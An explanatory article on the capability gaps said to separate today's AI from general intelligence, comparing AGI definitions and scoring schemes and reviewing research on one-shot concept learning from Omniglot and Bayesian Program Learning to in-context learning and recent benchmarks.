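# Capability gaps between today's AI and general intelligence: one-shot learning, transfer, abstraction, common sense and explanation

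## Narrow and general intelligence, and the capabilities said to separate them

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is a system competent only at the tasks it was built or trained for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers usually name several capabilities that separate the two: learning something new from a single example, retaining it, applying a skill to a different task (transfer), representing what different cases have in common (abstraction), everyday common sense, and explaining how one reached a conclusion. AI systems have lacked each of these at some point, and some of them until very recently. To be checkable, a claim that "AI cannot do X" therefore needs a model, a date and a description of the test.

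The usual example of narrow AI is a chess program. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of move sequences and scoring the position at the end of each. Its engineers had tuned the scoring rules for chess, so it could not have played draughts.

The language models behind today's chatbots are hard to classify as either narrow or general. Developers first train such a model on one task, predicting the next fragment of a text, but the resulting model can translate, write software, summarise a contract and discuss chess openings, which is far too wide a range to call narrow. Yet these models also have weaknesses that nobody would expect in a person of similar skill. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a chess endgame task on which Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company Anthropic, failed repeatedly. The agent had already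 loaded a chess library that could check whether its proposed positions were legal, but it did not run that check. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking.

### How the systems work, and how people test them

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these steps, the weights normally stay fixed. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call models "frozen" from then on because nothing a user tells them changes the weights.

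The context does change from one use to the next. It consists of the text, images and notes that a model can read while producing an answer. If a user puts three solved examples of an unfamiliar puzzle into the context, a model may well solve a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect ends when the context is gone. Many recent models also reason before answering by writing out intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. The same weights can therefore produce several different scores, and more effort does not always produce a higher one.

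A model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A better harness can raise a score with no change to the model. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare treating such a gain as greater intelligence to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the whole system changes what some tests measure. For example, a quiz on historical events measures memory only if the system cannot search the internet.

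Most figures about AI ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark loses its value when its questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way, and advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many common evaluations are outdated, contaminated or too narrow to reveal much about performance in real use.

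### Definitions of AGI

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work with general knowledge. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a book title for the researcher Ben Goertzel.

Current definitions of general intelligence measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" compares systems with skilled people. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a system is "competent AGI" if it beats the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" if it beats 90% of skilled people. The 2025 update still placed existing models lower, at "emerging AGI". The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.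 OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without having general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used the competing families of definition to assess the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a human ability profile, skill acquisition or levels of capability did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for newer models. The choice of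 definition would remain unsettled even with better models.

### Where the list of missing capabilities comes from

By the mid-2010s, neural networks had begun to approach human accuracy at recognising objects in photographs, and could play simple video games using only the pixels and the score. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) asked what these networks still lacked. Their answer included many of the capabilities now said to separate narrow from general intelligence.

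They mainly distinguish recognising patterns from building models of the world. A system that has learned that umbrellas and wet streets go together can predict one from the other. Someone with a causal model also knows that opening an umbrella will not make it rain. In their view, human learning consists largely of building such models, which people use to explain what they see, imagine what might have happened and plan.

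Two of the ingredients the paper proposes are present early in childhood. Infants have an intuitive physics, which leads them to expect objects to persist and be solid, and an intuitive psychology, an understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game assumes that the figure on the screen is seeking some things and avoiding others, and so quickly works out which objects are good and which are bad. The other ingredients, which concern learning itself, are causal models, compositionality (building new ideas out of familiar parts) and learning to learn, in which earlier learning makes the next task quicker to pick up. The last two are meant to explain how people learn so much from so little data, such as a new written character from a single example.

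The 2016 list overlaps with the capabilities now in dispute. Intuitive physics and psychology make up a good part of common sense, learning to learn covers transfer, and explanation depends on causal models. The list has no separate entry for retaining what has been learned, though later frameworks give it much weight. Ten years later, *Cognitive Dark Matter* still lists common sense, updating knowledge, producing new explanations and understanding other minds as difficulties for AI models.

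### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how far a system is from general intelligence, which a list of required abilities alone does not show. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the skill of its thinking. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed that theory using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and derive their ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

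| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
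| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones that are scored separately. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes reasoning about other minds. In one question, Mary carries a can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the system must judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for questions of this kind but no points for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

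The scheme specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Graders may use the best tests available at the time, which protects the scheme against contamination but also means that two careful graders can reach different totals.

These totals are out of date, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 about 150, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Nobody appears to have published a ten-ability score for any 2026 model. In August 2026 the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, takes its scores from the 2025 table. Khoja, who helped write the definition, forecast a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95 by the end of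 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In the same essay, Khoja and Hiscott argue that ordinary engineering will close most of the remaining gaps and that only lasting memory needs a breakthrough.

### What an average hides

GPT-5 scores ten in some abilities and zero in memory storage, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile. The total score hides this unevenness, because ten points in mathematics offset a complete failure elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities do not substitute for one another like this. Reasoning relies on working memory, for example, and learning relies on durable storage, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the whole system.

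Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages. With ability scores s₁ to sₙ on a scale from 0 to 100, the average of order p is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence. The limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The final score is the average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. Two invented systems illustrate the effect. One scores 50 on all ten abilities, and the other scores 90 on five and 10 on the other five.

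| Way of averaging | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |
| Fourati's score | 50 | 31.5 |

On this measure GPT-4 falls to 7% and GPT-5 to 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, a point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now print.)

The complaint is sound, but the figure of 24% is less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 has a score of zero, which would make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number, and GPT-5's resulting geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. A number ten times as large would raise the mean by about a quarter. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which the Pro version scored about 18%. This is weak support, because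 percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The two sides disagree only slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scored 90 points overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

Models also show uneven abilities on *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking. Models with similar overall scores differ visibly across seven cognitive categories. Other kinds of unevenness would not appear in a table of abilities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases in which larger models did worse than smaller ones, more reasoning steps lowered accuracy, or performance collapsed as problems got harder. The widest contrast may be between software and physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites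 the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, in which robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks while scores on software benchmarks rise sharply. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills, so that gap would not lower a system's score on their measure.

### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 gives no overall score. Burnell and colleagues name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and impulse control. They add two more, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the eight at once. They leave out speed, which counts for a tenth of the Hendrycks score, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They want evaluators to measure it separately.

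Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Last, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results side by side.

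On this reading, a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but even then the paper recommends further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

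The framework is so far only a plan. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and no scores for real ones seem to have been published, in 2026 or earlier. One reason is that many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which include several of the capabilities that supposedly separate narrow from general intelligence. Many of the good benchmarks in other areas are public and so open to contamination. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, added executive functions to the list of gaps and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in all five areas, with results due on June 1, 2026.

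### Does a human list fit machines?

Both schemes start from human psychology, which may not be the right place to start. Lake and colleagues quote a textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others "stopped imitating birds" and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They respond that their argument is directed at AI that takes inspiration from human thought, and concede that it has little bearing on other AI.

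The statistics behind the human list give a more specific reason for doubt. Factor analysis identified the broad abilities from how scores vary among people, and in people these abilities are strongly correlated, which is why a short test can reveal a good deal about someone. The method was not built on patterns such as full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, and a test that isolates one ability in a person may measure something else in a machine. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of reasoning with visual patterns, is an example. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When the same puzzles were described in words, the models gained between 15 and 40 points and beat most people, so much of what looked like weak reasoning was difficulty perceiving the images.

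Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and they expect machines to have processes that people lack. Language models, for example, already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Their framework is therefore designed to assess what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter on that point. If a harness lets a model write notes to a file and read them back the next day, they would probably class this with what they call "capability contortions", in which a strength such as a long context covers for a missing ability such as lasting memory. They expect such workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues count the file as part of the system, so they would credit the system with memory, provided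 the people it is compared with may keep notes too.

Human-derived tests remain the natural choice for anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people, because a system that falls behind on one of them has not matched human generality. It is less certain how such a failure affects the work the system can do. A system that plans badly ought to struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show such links between the faculties and practical tasks.

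## Learning a new concept from one example

A child who hears a new word once, for an object the child cannot yet name, can often use the word correctly from then on. Psychologists call this fast mapping. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett described it in 1978, after asking nursery-school children to fetch the "chromium" tray, which was olive green, and not the tray in a colour they already knew. The experimenters had invented this use of the word, yet many of the children kept some idea of its meaning after one brief exchange. In AI, one-shot learning means learning a new concept from a single example, while few-shot learning uses a handful.

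Logically, one example should not be enough to learn a concept. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word probably means "rabbit", but "animal", "running" and "rabbit's ear" fit the scene equally well. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) treats an object as a set of attributes and a concept as any combination of them. An object with n attributes then fits 2ⁿ − 1 concepts, so three attributes allow seven concepts and ten allow 1,023. A counterexample can rule out as little as one concept. If the object has attributes a, b and c, and the learner then meets something that has only b and is not a gavagai, this rules out "b" as the meaning but leaves the other six, including "a and b". The count also assumes that somebody has already listed the attributes, and in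 a real scene the list is endless.

The learner must therefore rely mostly on its priors, meaning what it knows or assumes before it sees the example. Developmental psychologists have found several in children. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on the shape bias: children extend a new name more readily to things of the same shape than to things of the same colour or texture. Another prior is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. If a toddler sees a ball and an unfamiliar gadget and an adult says "find the dax", the toddler tends to pick the gadget. Children learn some other words gradually, over many scenes. As *GAVAGAI* (2026) explains, no single scene may settle what "ball" means, but over many scenes the word turns up with balls and with little else.

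### The Omniglot test

Before large language models, the best-known test of one-shot learning in machines was Omniglot, which dates from 2015. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes it as a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Omniglot's creators chose handwriting because characters are far more complex than the artificial shapes of older psychology experiments, but still simple enough for a machine to pick up most of the structure that people see in them (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, *The Omniglot challenge*, 2019).

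In the main test, the learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character in a grid of 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Machines may first train on 964 characters from 30 alphabets, including recordings of how people drew them, but not on any of the characters in the test.

People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. A convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images at the time, was wrong 13.5% of the time. It had learned to tell apart the 964 background characters and used the same visual features to compare the new ones. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that Lake and his co-authors built for the test, was wrong 3.3% of the time. People's true error rate is probably lower than 4.5%, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so the result does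 not quite show that BPL is better than people.

### A small program for each character

BPL treats a character as a short program for drawing it. To build the program, BPL first chooses the number of strokes. It then makes each stroke from a library of simple pen movements and chooses a relation, which sets whether the stroke begins independently of earlier strokes, at the start or end of one, or somewhere along one. Each run of the program produces a slightly different drawing of the same character, because BPL also models an unsteady hand and differences in size and position.

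The prior comes from the background alphabets. From them BPL learns which pen movements are common, how many strokes characters usually have and how strokes tend to join. Given one image of a new character, it works backwards. It thins the ink to a skeleton, tries out many paths that a pen could have taken over it, and keeps the few programs with the best scores. The scoring uses Bayes' rule. For a program h and an image x,

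P(h | x) = P(x | h) · P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) · P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of program h before BPL receives an image, and P(x | h) is the likelihood, the probability that the program would produce image x. The sum runs over all the programs under consideration, and P(h | x) is the probability of the program given the image.

An example with invented numbers shows what the prior contributes. Suppose the new character looks like a plus sign. One program draws two long strokes that cross, and the other draws four short strokes that meet in the middle. The first construction is 40 times as common as the second in known alphabets, so the priors are 40/41 and 1/41. The second program fits the image slightly better because four separate strokes can follow the wobbles in the ink more closely, so its likelihood is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

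| Program | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing strokes | 0.976 | 0.3 | 0.293 | 97% |
| Four meeting strokes | 0.024 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 3% |

The better-fitting program loses because it describes an unusual way to draw a character.

The choice of program matters when a second drawing appears. If the crossbar is tilted in that drawing, the two-stroke program can produce the tilt with one small slip of the pen, whereas the four-stroke program needs two separate slips that happen to match. A program that captures how people make a character therefore also predicts how its drawings will vary, which a single image cannot show. To choose among the 20 characters in the grid, BPL in effect estimates how probable it is that the same program produced both drawings. All the characters have the same prior probability, so BPL picks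 the one with the highest likelihood. If a drawing has a probability of 0.02 under one character's program and 0.001 under its only serious rival, the first character's posterior probability is about 95%.

Because BPL learns a program, it can also draw. Its creators asked human judges to tell its drawings from people's. When BPL drew new examples of a character it had seen once, the judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than chance. When it invented new characters to match an alphabet, they were right 49% of the time. It was less convincing at reproducing the order and direction of a person's strokes, where the judges were right 59% of the time. Lake and colleagues think the real challenge of Omniglot is to build a single model that can recognise characters, work out their strokes, draw new examples, extend an alphabet and invent characters from scratch.

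An obvious objection to BPL is that its designers built in too much knowledge about strokes and how a pen moves, which would not help it learn what a rabbit is. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are controversial, but reply that people never learn anything from scratch either. By contrast, *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) requires a system to begin as a blank slate, with no exposure to other characters. But even such a system has priors in its design, since a learner without any would have no grounds for choosing among the endless concepts that fit its example.

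### Networks that practise one-shot learning

Neural networks caught up using a different method, called meta-learning or learning to learn. In 2016 Vinyals and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on a long series of small one-shot problems, or episodes. In each episode, the network gets one example each of a few characters from the background set and has to classify a new drawing. After tens of thousands of episodes, the network is good at this type of problem and can attempt it with characters it has not seen before.

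Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017, are a simple version. A network f turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The prototype of a class k is the average position of its examples:

cₖ = (1 / nₖ) · Σ f(xᵢ)

where nₖ is the number of examples. With one example, the prototype is simply that example's point. The squared distance from a new image x to the prototype is

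dₖ = Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − cₖⱼ)²

where j runs over the numbers in the list. The probability of each class falls as the distance grows:

P(k | x) = exp(−dₖ) / Σₘ exp(−dₘ)

If two classes are at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 88%. Nothing in the network changes when it is given a new character. All its prior knowledge is in f, which has been trained to place drawings of the same character close together. A related method called MAML does change the weights. Its training finds starting weights from which a few ordinary training steps on the new examples are enough.

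Prototypical networks had a published error rate of 4.0% and MAML 4.2%, both slightly below the human figure, but on an easier test. Vinyals and colleagues introduced this version, which draws its 20 characters from different alphabets. Letters of one script often resemble one another, while letters from different scripts may differ in their whole style, which makes them easier to tell apart. The networks also had far more practice, training on 4,800 characters from 40 alphabets. That total counts each character's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as three additional characters.

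Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network for the original test to see how much of the progress was real. The table gives error rates.

| System | Original test | Original test, 5 background alphabets | Original test, rotated characters added | Between-alphabet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% at most | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% | – | – |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
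| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

On the original test, the prototypical network did no better than the ordinary convolutional network of 2015. Adding the rotated characters to its training data alone cut its error from 13.7% to 6.0%, and the easier test and ten extra alphabets together brought it down to 4.0%. With only five alphabets to learn from, which is closer to what a person has, the network got almost a third of the answers wrong, while BPL's error barely rose.

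However, one neural network, the attentive recurrent comparator, had a lower error rate than people on characters from a single alphabet. It compares two images piece by piece, and its error rate was 1.5% after training on rotated and artificially distorted characters. So by 2018 neural networks could match people at learning a character from one example if they had first had far more practice with other characters. As of 2019, though, only BPL had attempted all five tasks.

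### Learning inside the context

In-context learning in large language models made this kind of special training unnecessary. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., OpenAI, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its context. Training on text prediction can produce this ability because many passages in ordinary text set up a pattern and continue it, and a model predicts them better if it learns the pattern as it reads.

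Suppose a model is given a prompt of three lines: "robin: dax", then "trout: wug", then "sparrow:". A capable model continues with "dax", although it has seen each invented word only once. The prompt contains a small gavagai problem, because "dax" and "wug" could mean "bird" and "fish" or "flies" and "swims". A sparrow fits "dax" on both readings. If the last line were "penguin:", the first reading would give "dax" and the second "wug".

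Part of the mechanism is known. Language models contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes two heads that work as a pair. The first attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier word whose record matches the current word, and makes that earlier word more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Quillfeather" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the pair raises the probability of "Quillfeather". Exact copying would not solve the sparrow prompt, since "sparrow" has not appeared before. But the paper also reports induction heads in a larger model that matched items of the same kind. A head like this could match the sparrow to the robin and copy what came after "robin".

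The evidence that these heads matter is strong for small models. The heads form during a short period of training, when models also become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the only evidence was that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement, so other mechanisms could also explain it.

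Another line of work describes what the whole computation achieves. Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that every document has some hidden theme or task that makes its parts hang together. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what that is. If c stands for a possible hidden task,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | c, prompt) · P(c | prompt)

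where the sum runs over the possible tasks. In the example, suppose the first two lines make "bird or fish" 80% probable and "flies or swims" 20%. After "penguin:", a model that follows the formula gives "dax" a probability of 80% and "wug" 20%. This is the same reasoning as BPL's. The difference is where the priors come from: BPL learns them from pen strokes, and a language model from how often each kind of task occurs in its training text. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the model, which is why Xie and colleagues call the inference implicit.

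They supported the account with a proof for simplified documents and with experiments on small networks trained on artificial text. The account does not explain everything. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues trained small networks on simple numerical prediction tasks. When the training tasks were varied enough, the networks solved new ones better than a Bayesian learner whose prior contained only the training tasks. These early studies used models far smaller than current ones. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes components and the other describes the result they produce.

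### Do models have a child's priors?

If priors determine what a learner takes from one example, it matters whether models share children's priors. Language models do not seem to acquire mutual exclusivity, the tendency to connect a new name with a new thing, from text alone, at least on a small scale. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) found that models trained on about as much speech as a child hears learn to expect names that have already come up instead. The paper's explanation is that mutual exclusivity links words to objects, and a model that has only text has no objects.

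Pictures alone do not fix this. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take in images along with text, and found only a weak preference for giving new names to new objects. But developers can build in the preference. The method in *GAVAGAI* matches the words in a caption to regions of the picture and discourages matching several words to the same region. On video from infants' head-mounted cameras, it raised a model's accuracy at matching words to pictures from 32.4% to 48.7%. The method also allows a word to refer to nothing in view, so mutual exclusivity may account for only part of the gain.

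### Working out what defines a concept

Ogata and colleagues built their Gavagai Benchmark around Quine's problem and ran it on recent frontier models. They used an image generator to make pictures of animals, each with one of eight body shapes, one of five skin textures and one of five patterns, such as a horse with snake scales and cow patches. A model is given one picture that belongs to an unnamed concept and between one and five that do not. It then classifies eight new pictures by whether they belong to the concept, and two of them do. The score is the average of its accuracy on the pictures that belong and its accuracy on those that do not, so guessing gives 50%.

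OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 74.8% when given only the labelled pictures. The scores rose to 88.6% and 90.4% after the researchers told the models that exactly one of three attributes (shape, texture or pattern) defined the concept. Both models did best when shape was the defining attribute and worst when it was pattern.

Ogata and colleagues conclude that models have trouble working out which attributes to consider. That is plausible, but the version without hints is also ambiguous. If the example is a horse with scales and patches and the counterexample is a pig with scales and patches, the concept could equally be "horse" or "scaly horse". The new pictures that belong to the concept share only the defining attribute with the example, so a model that interprets the concept as "scaly horse" will reject a woolly horse. A model that always required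 a full match would score exactly 50% without making a logical mistake.

The researchers examined this by giving the two parts of the hint separately to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 63.1% when told only that a single hidden rule explained the labels. Its score rose to 65.6% when it was also told which three attributes to consider, even though combinations were still allowed. It fell to 59.3% when the model was told instead that a single property mattered, but not which properties to consider. For this model, the difficulty does seem to be finding the attributes. Because of the cost, the researchers did not run these versions on GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, so nobody knows how much of their 16- or 17-point improvement came from removing the ambiguity. The benchmark also has no human scores, and the shape bias suggests that people might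 guess wrong too when texture or pattern defines the concept.

Low scores on this benchmark can have different causes. InternVL3.5 38B, an open-weight model, scored 61.7% with pictures but 95.9% when given correct written descriptions of every picture, so its main problem was perceiving what the pictures showed. Gemma 4 12B scored 61.0% with pictures and only 55.3% with the descriptions. It made no mistakes when told the rule, so it could apply a concept but could not work one out from examples.

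The harness, meaning the software around the model, also affects the score. One harness has the model propose several rules, check each against every example in separate steps, and apply the one that fits best. This raised the score of Qwen3-VL 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 55.1% to 69.3% without any hint about the attributes. Asking the model to reason step by step in a single answer raised its score only to 59.5%.

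A second part of the benchmark uses photographs of 297 species that biologists have formally described since 2025, so models are unlikely to have learned their names. The model sees one picture of the new species and three of its relatives. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 86.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 85.2%. The much smaller Gemma 4 12B reached 86.1%, though it scored far below them on the artificial animals when all three had the same hint. General visual similarity seems to be enough for many of the correct answers. BioCLIP 2, an image-recognition network for living things that only compares pictures, scored 78.4%. When the relatives came from the same genus, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon both dropped to about 76%.

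### How far a new word extends

Once a learner has a name for a new object, it must decide how different another object can be and still have that name. Tür and colleagues studied this with pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones, 30 hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 that resemble nothing in the real world. They gave each an invented name, even the familiar ones, so a chair became a "blomwich". They then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, bending the shape or changing the colour.

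In one experiment, five models saw an object once with its new name, among four distractors, and then had to name an altered version. They used the new name most for new objects and least for familiar ones. That looks like mutual exclusivity, although a model may simply prefer a word it knows well. The result makes it harder to interpret the weak preference that Thai and colleagues found, because the two tests differ. This experiment tested whether models avoid a second name for a familiar object such as a chair, while Thai and colleagues tested whether models choose the unfamiliar object when someone says "dax".

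In another experiment, the models and 30 people rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and the altered picture could share the name, with the people giving 2,400 ratings in all. Models and people largely agreed about which kinds of change mattered. Both gave lower ratings for missing or added parts than for a new colour, and the correlation between their average ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the model. But the models' ratings were much higher. By the tenth step of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average ratings had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6.

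People were also stricter about new objects than familiar ones. By the last step, they rated altered versions of the new objects two points lower, whereas the models' ratings were about the same for both kinds. Tür and colleagues connect this to psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe categories have a hidden nature that changes in appearance don't affect. On this view, people still consider a chair with odd legs a chair, but they don't know what is essential to an object they have seen only once. The models' ratings seem to depend mainly on how similar the pictures look.

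Some of the leniency may have nothing to do with concepts. When the researchers showed one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it gave 30% of them a 6. They didn't run this check on the other models. All five models were small or old for 2026. The two commercial ones were GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

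### What people gain from an example

*VideoNet* (2026) measures how much examples help, using newer models and a human comparison. It covers 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including skateboarding, crochet and medical examinations. The viewer must say whether a clip shows a named action, and half the clips instead show a very similar one, such as a different kind of basketball dunk. The actions have real names that a model may already know, so the score without examples partly measures prior knowledge, and the improvement from examples is closer to a measure of learning.

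| | No example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.0% | 69.7% | 67.2% |

People who had read a definition of the action scored 69.1% with no examples and 82.7% with three, a gain of 13.6 points. GPT-5.4 gained four points from the examples. The human scores come from a sample of 698 questions, and each human answer is the majority vote of three people. This favors people in a direct comparison with a model that answers alone, but it affects the gain less because both human scores use it.

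Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse with one example because it rejected too many clips that did show the action. Its accuracy on those clips fell from 65.1% to 46.5%, while its accuracy on the other clips rose from 78.9% to 92.8%. Tür and colleagues found the opposite problem, leniency. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. In a test without examples, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to concentrate on the defining elements of an action and allow for variation. Its accuracy on matching clips rose from 71% to 90%, but it accepted so many wrong clips that its overall accuracy hardly changed. At least in the models tested, the wording of the question seems to strongly affect how broadly a model applies a concept.

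Some people also do better than models after a few minutes of instruction. In *KamonBench* (2026), 32 volunteers read a short introduction to Japanese family crests, which combine standard motifs with modifications and arrangements such as "overlapping" or "stacked". They then identified these elements in ten new crests, making between zero and ten errors. GPT-5.4 made three errors, and 44% of the volunteers did at least as well. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten, the same as the worst volunteer result. With only ten crests, the difference between the two models could be partly luck.

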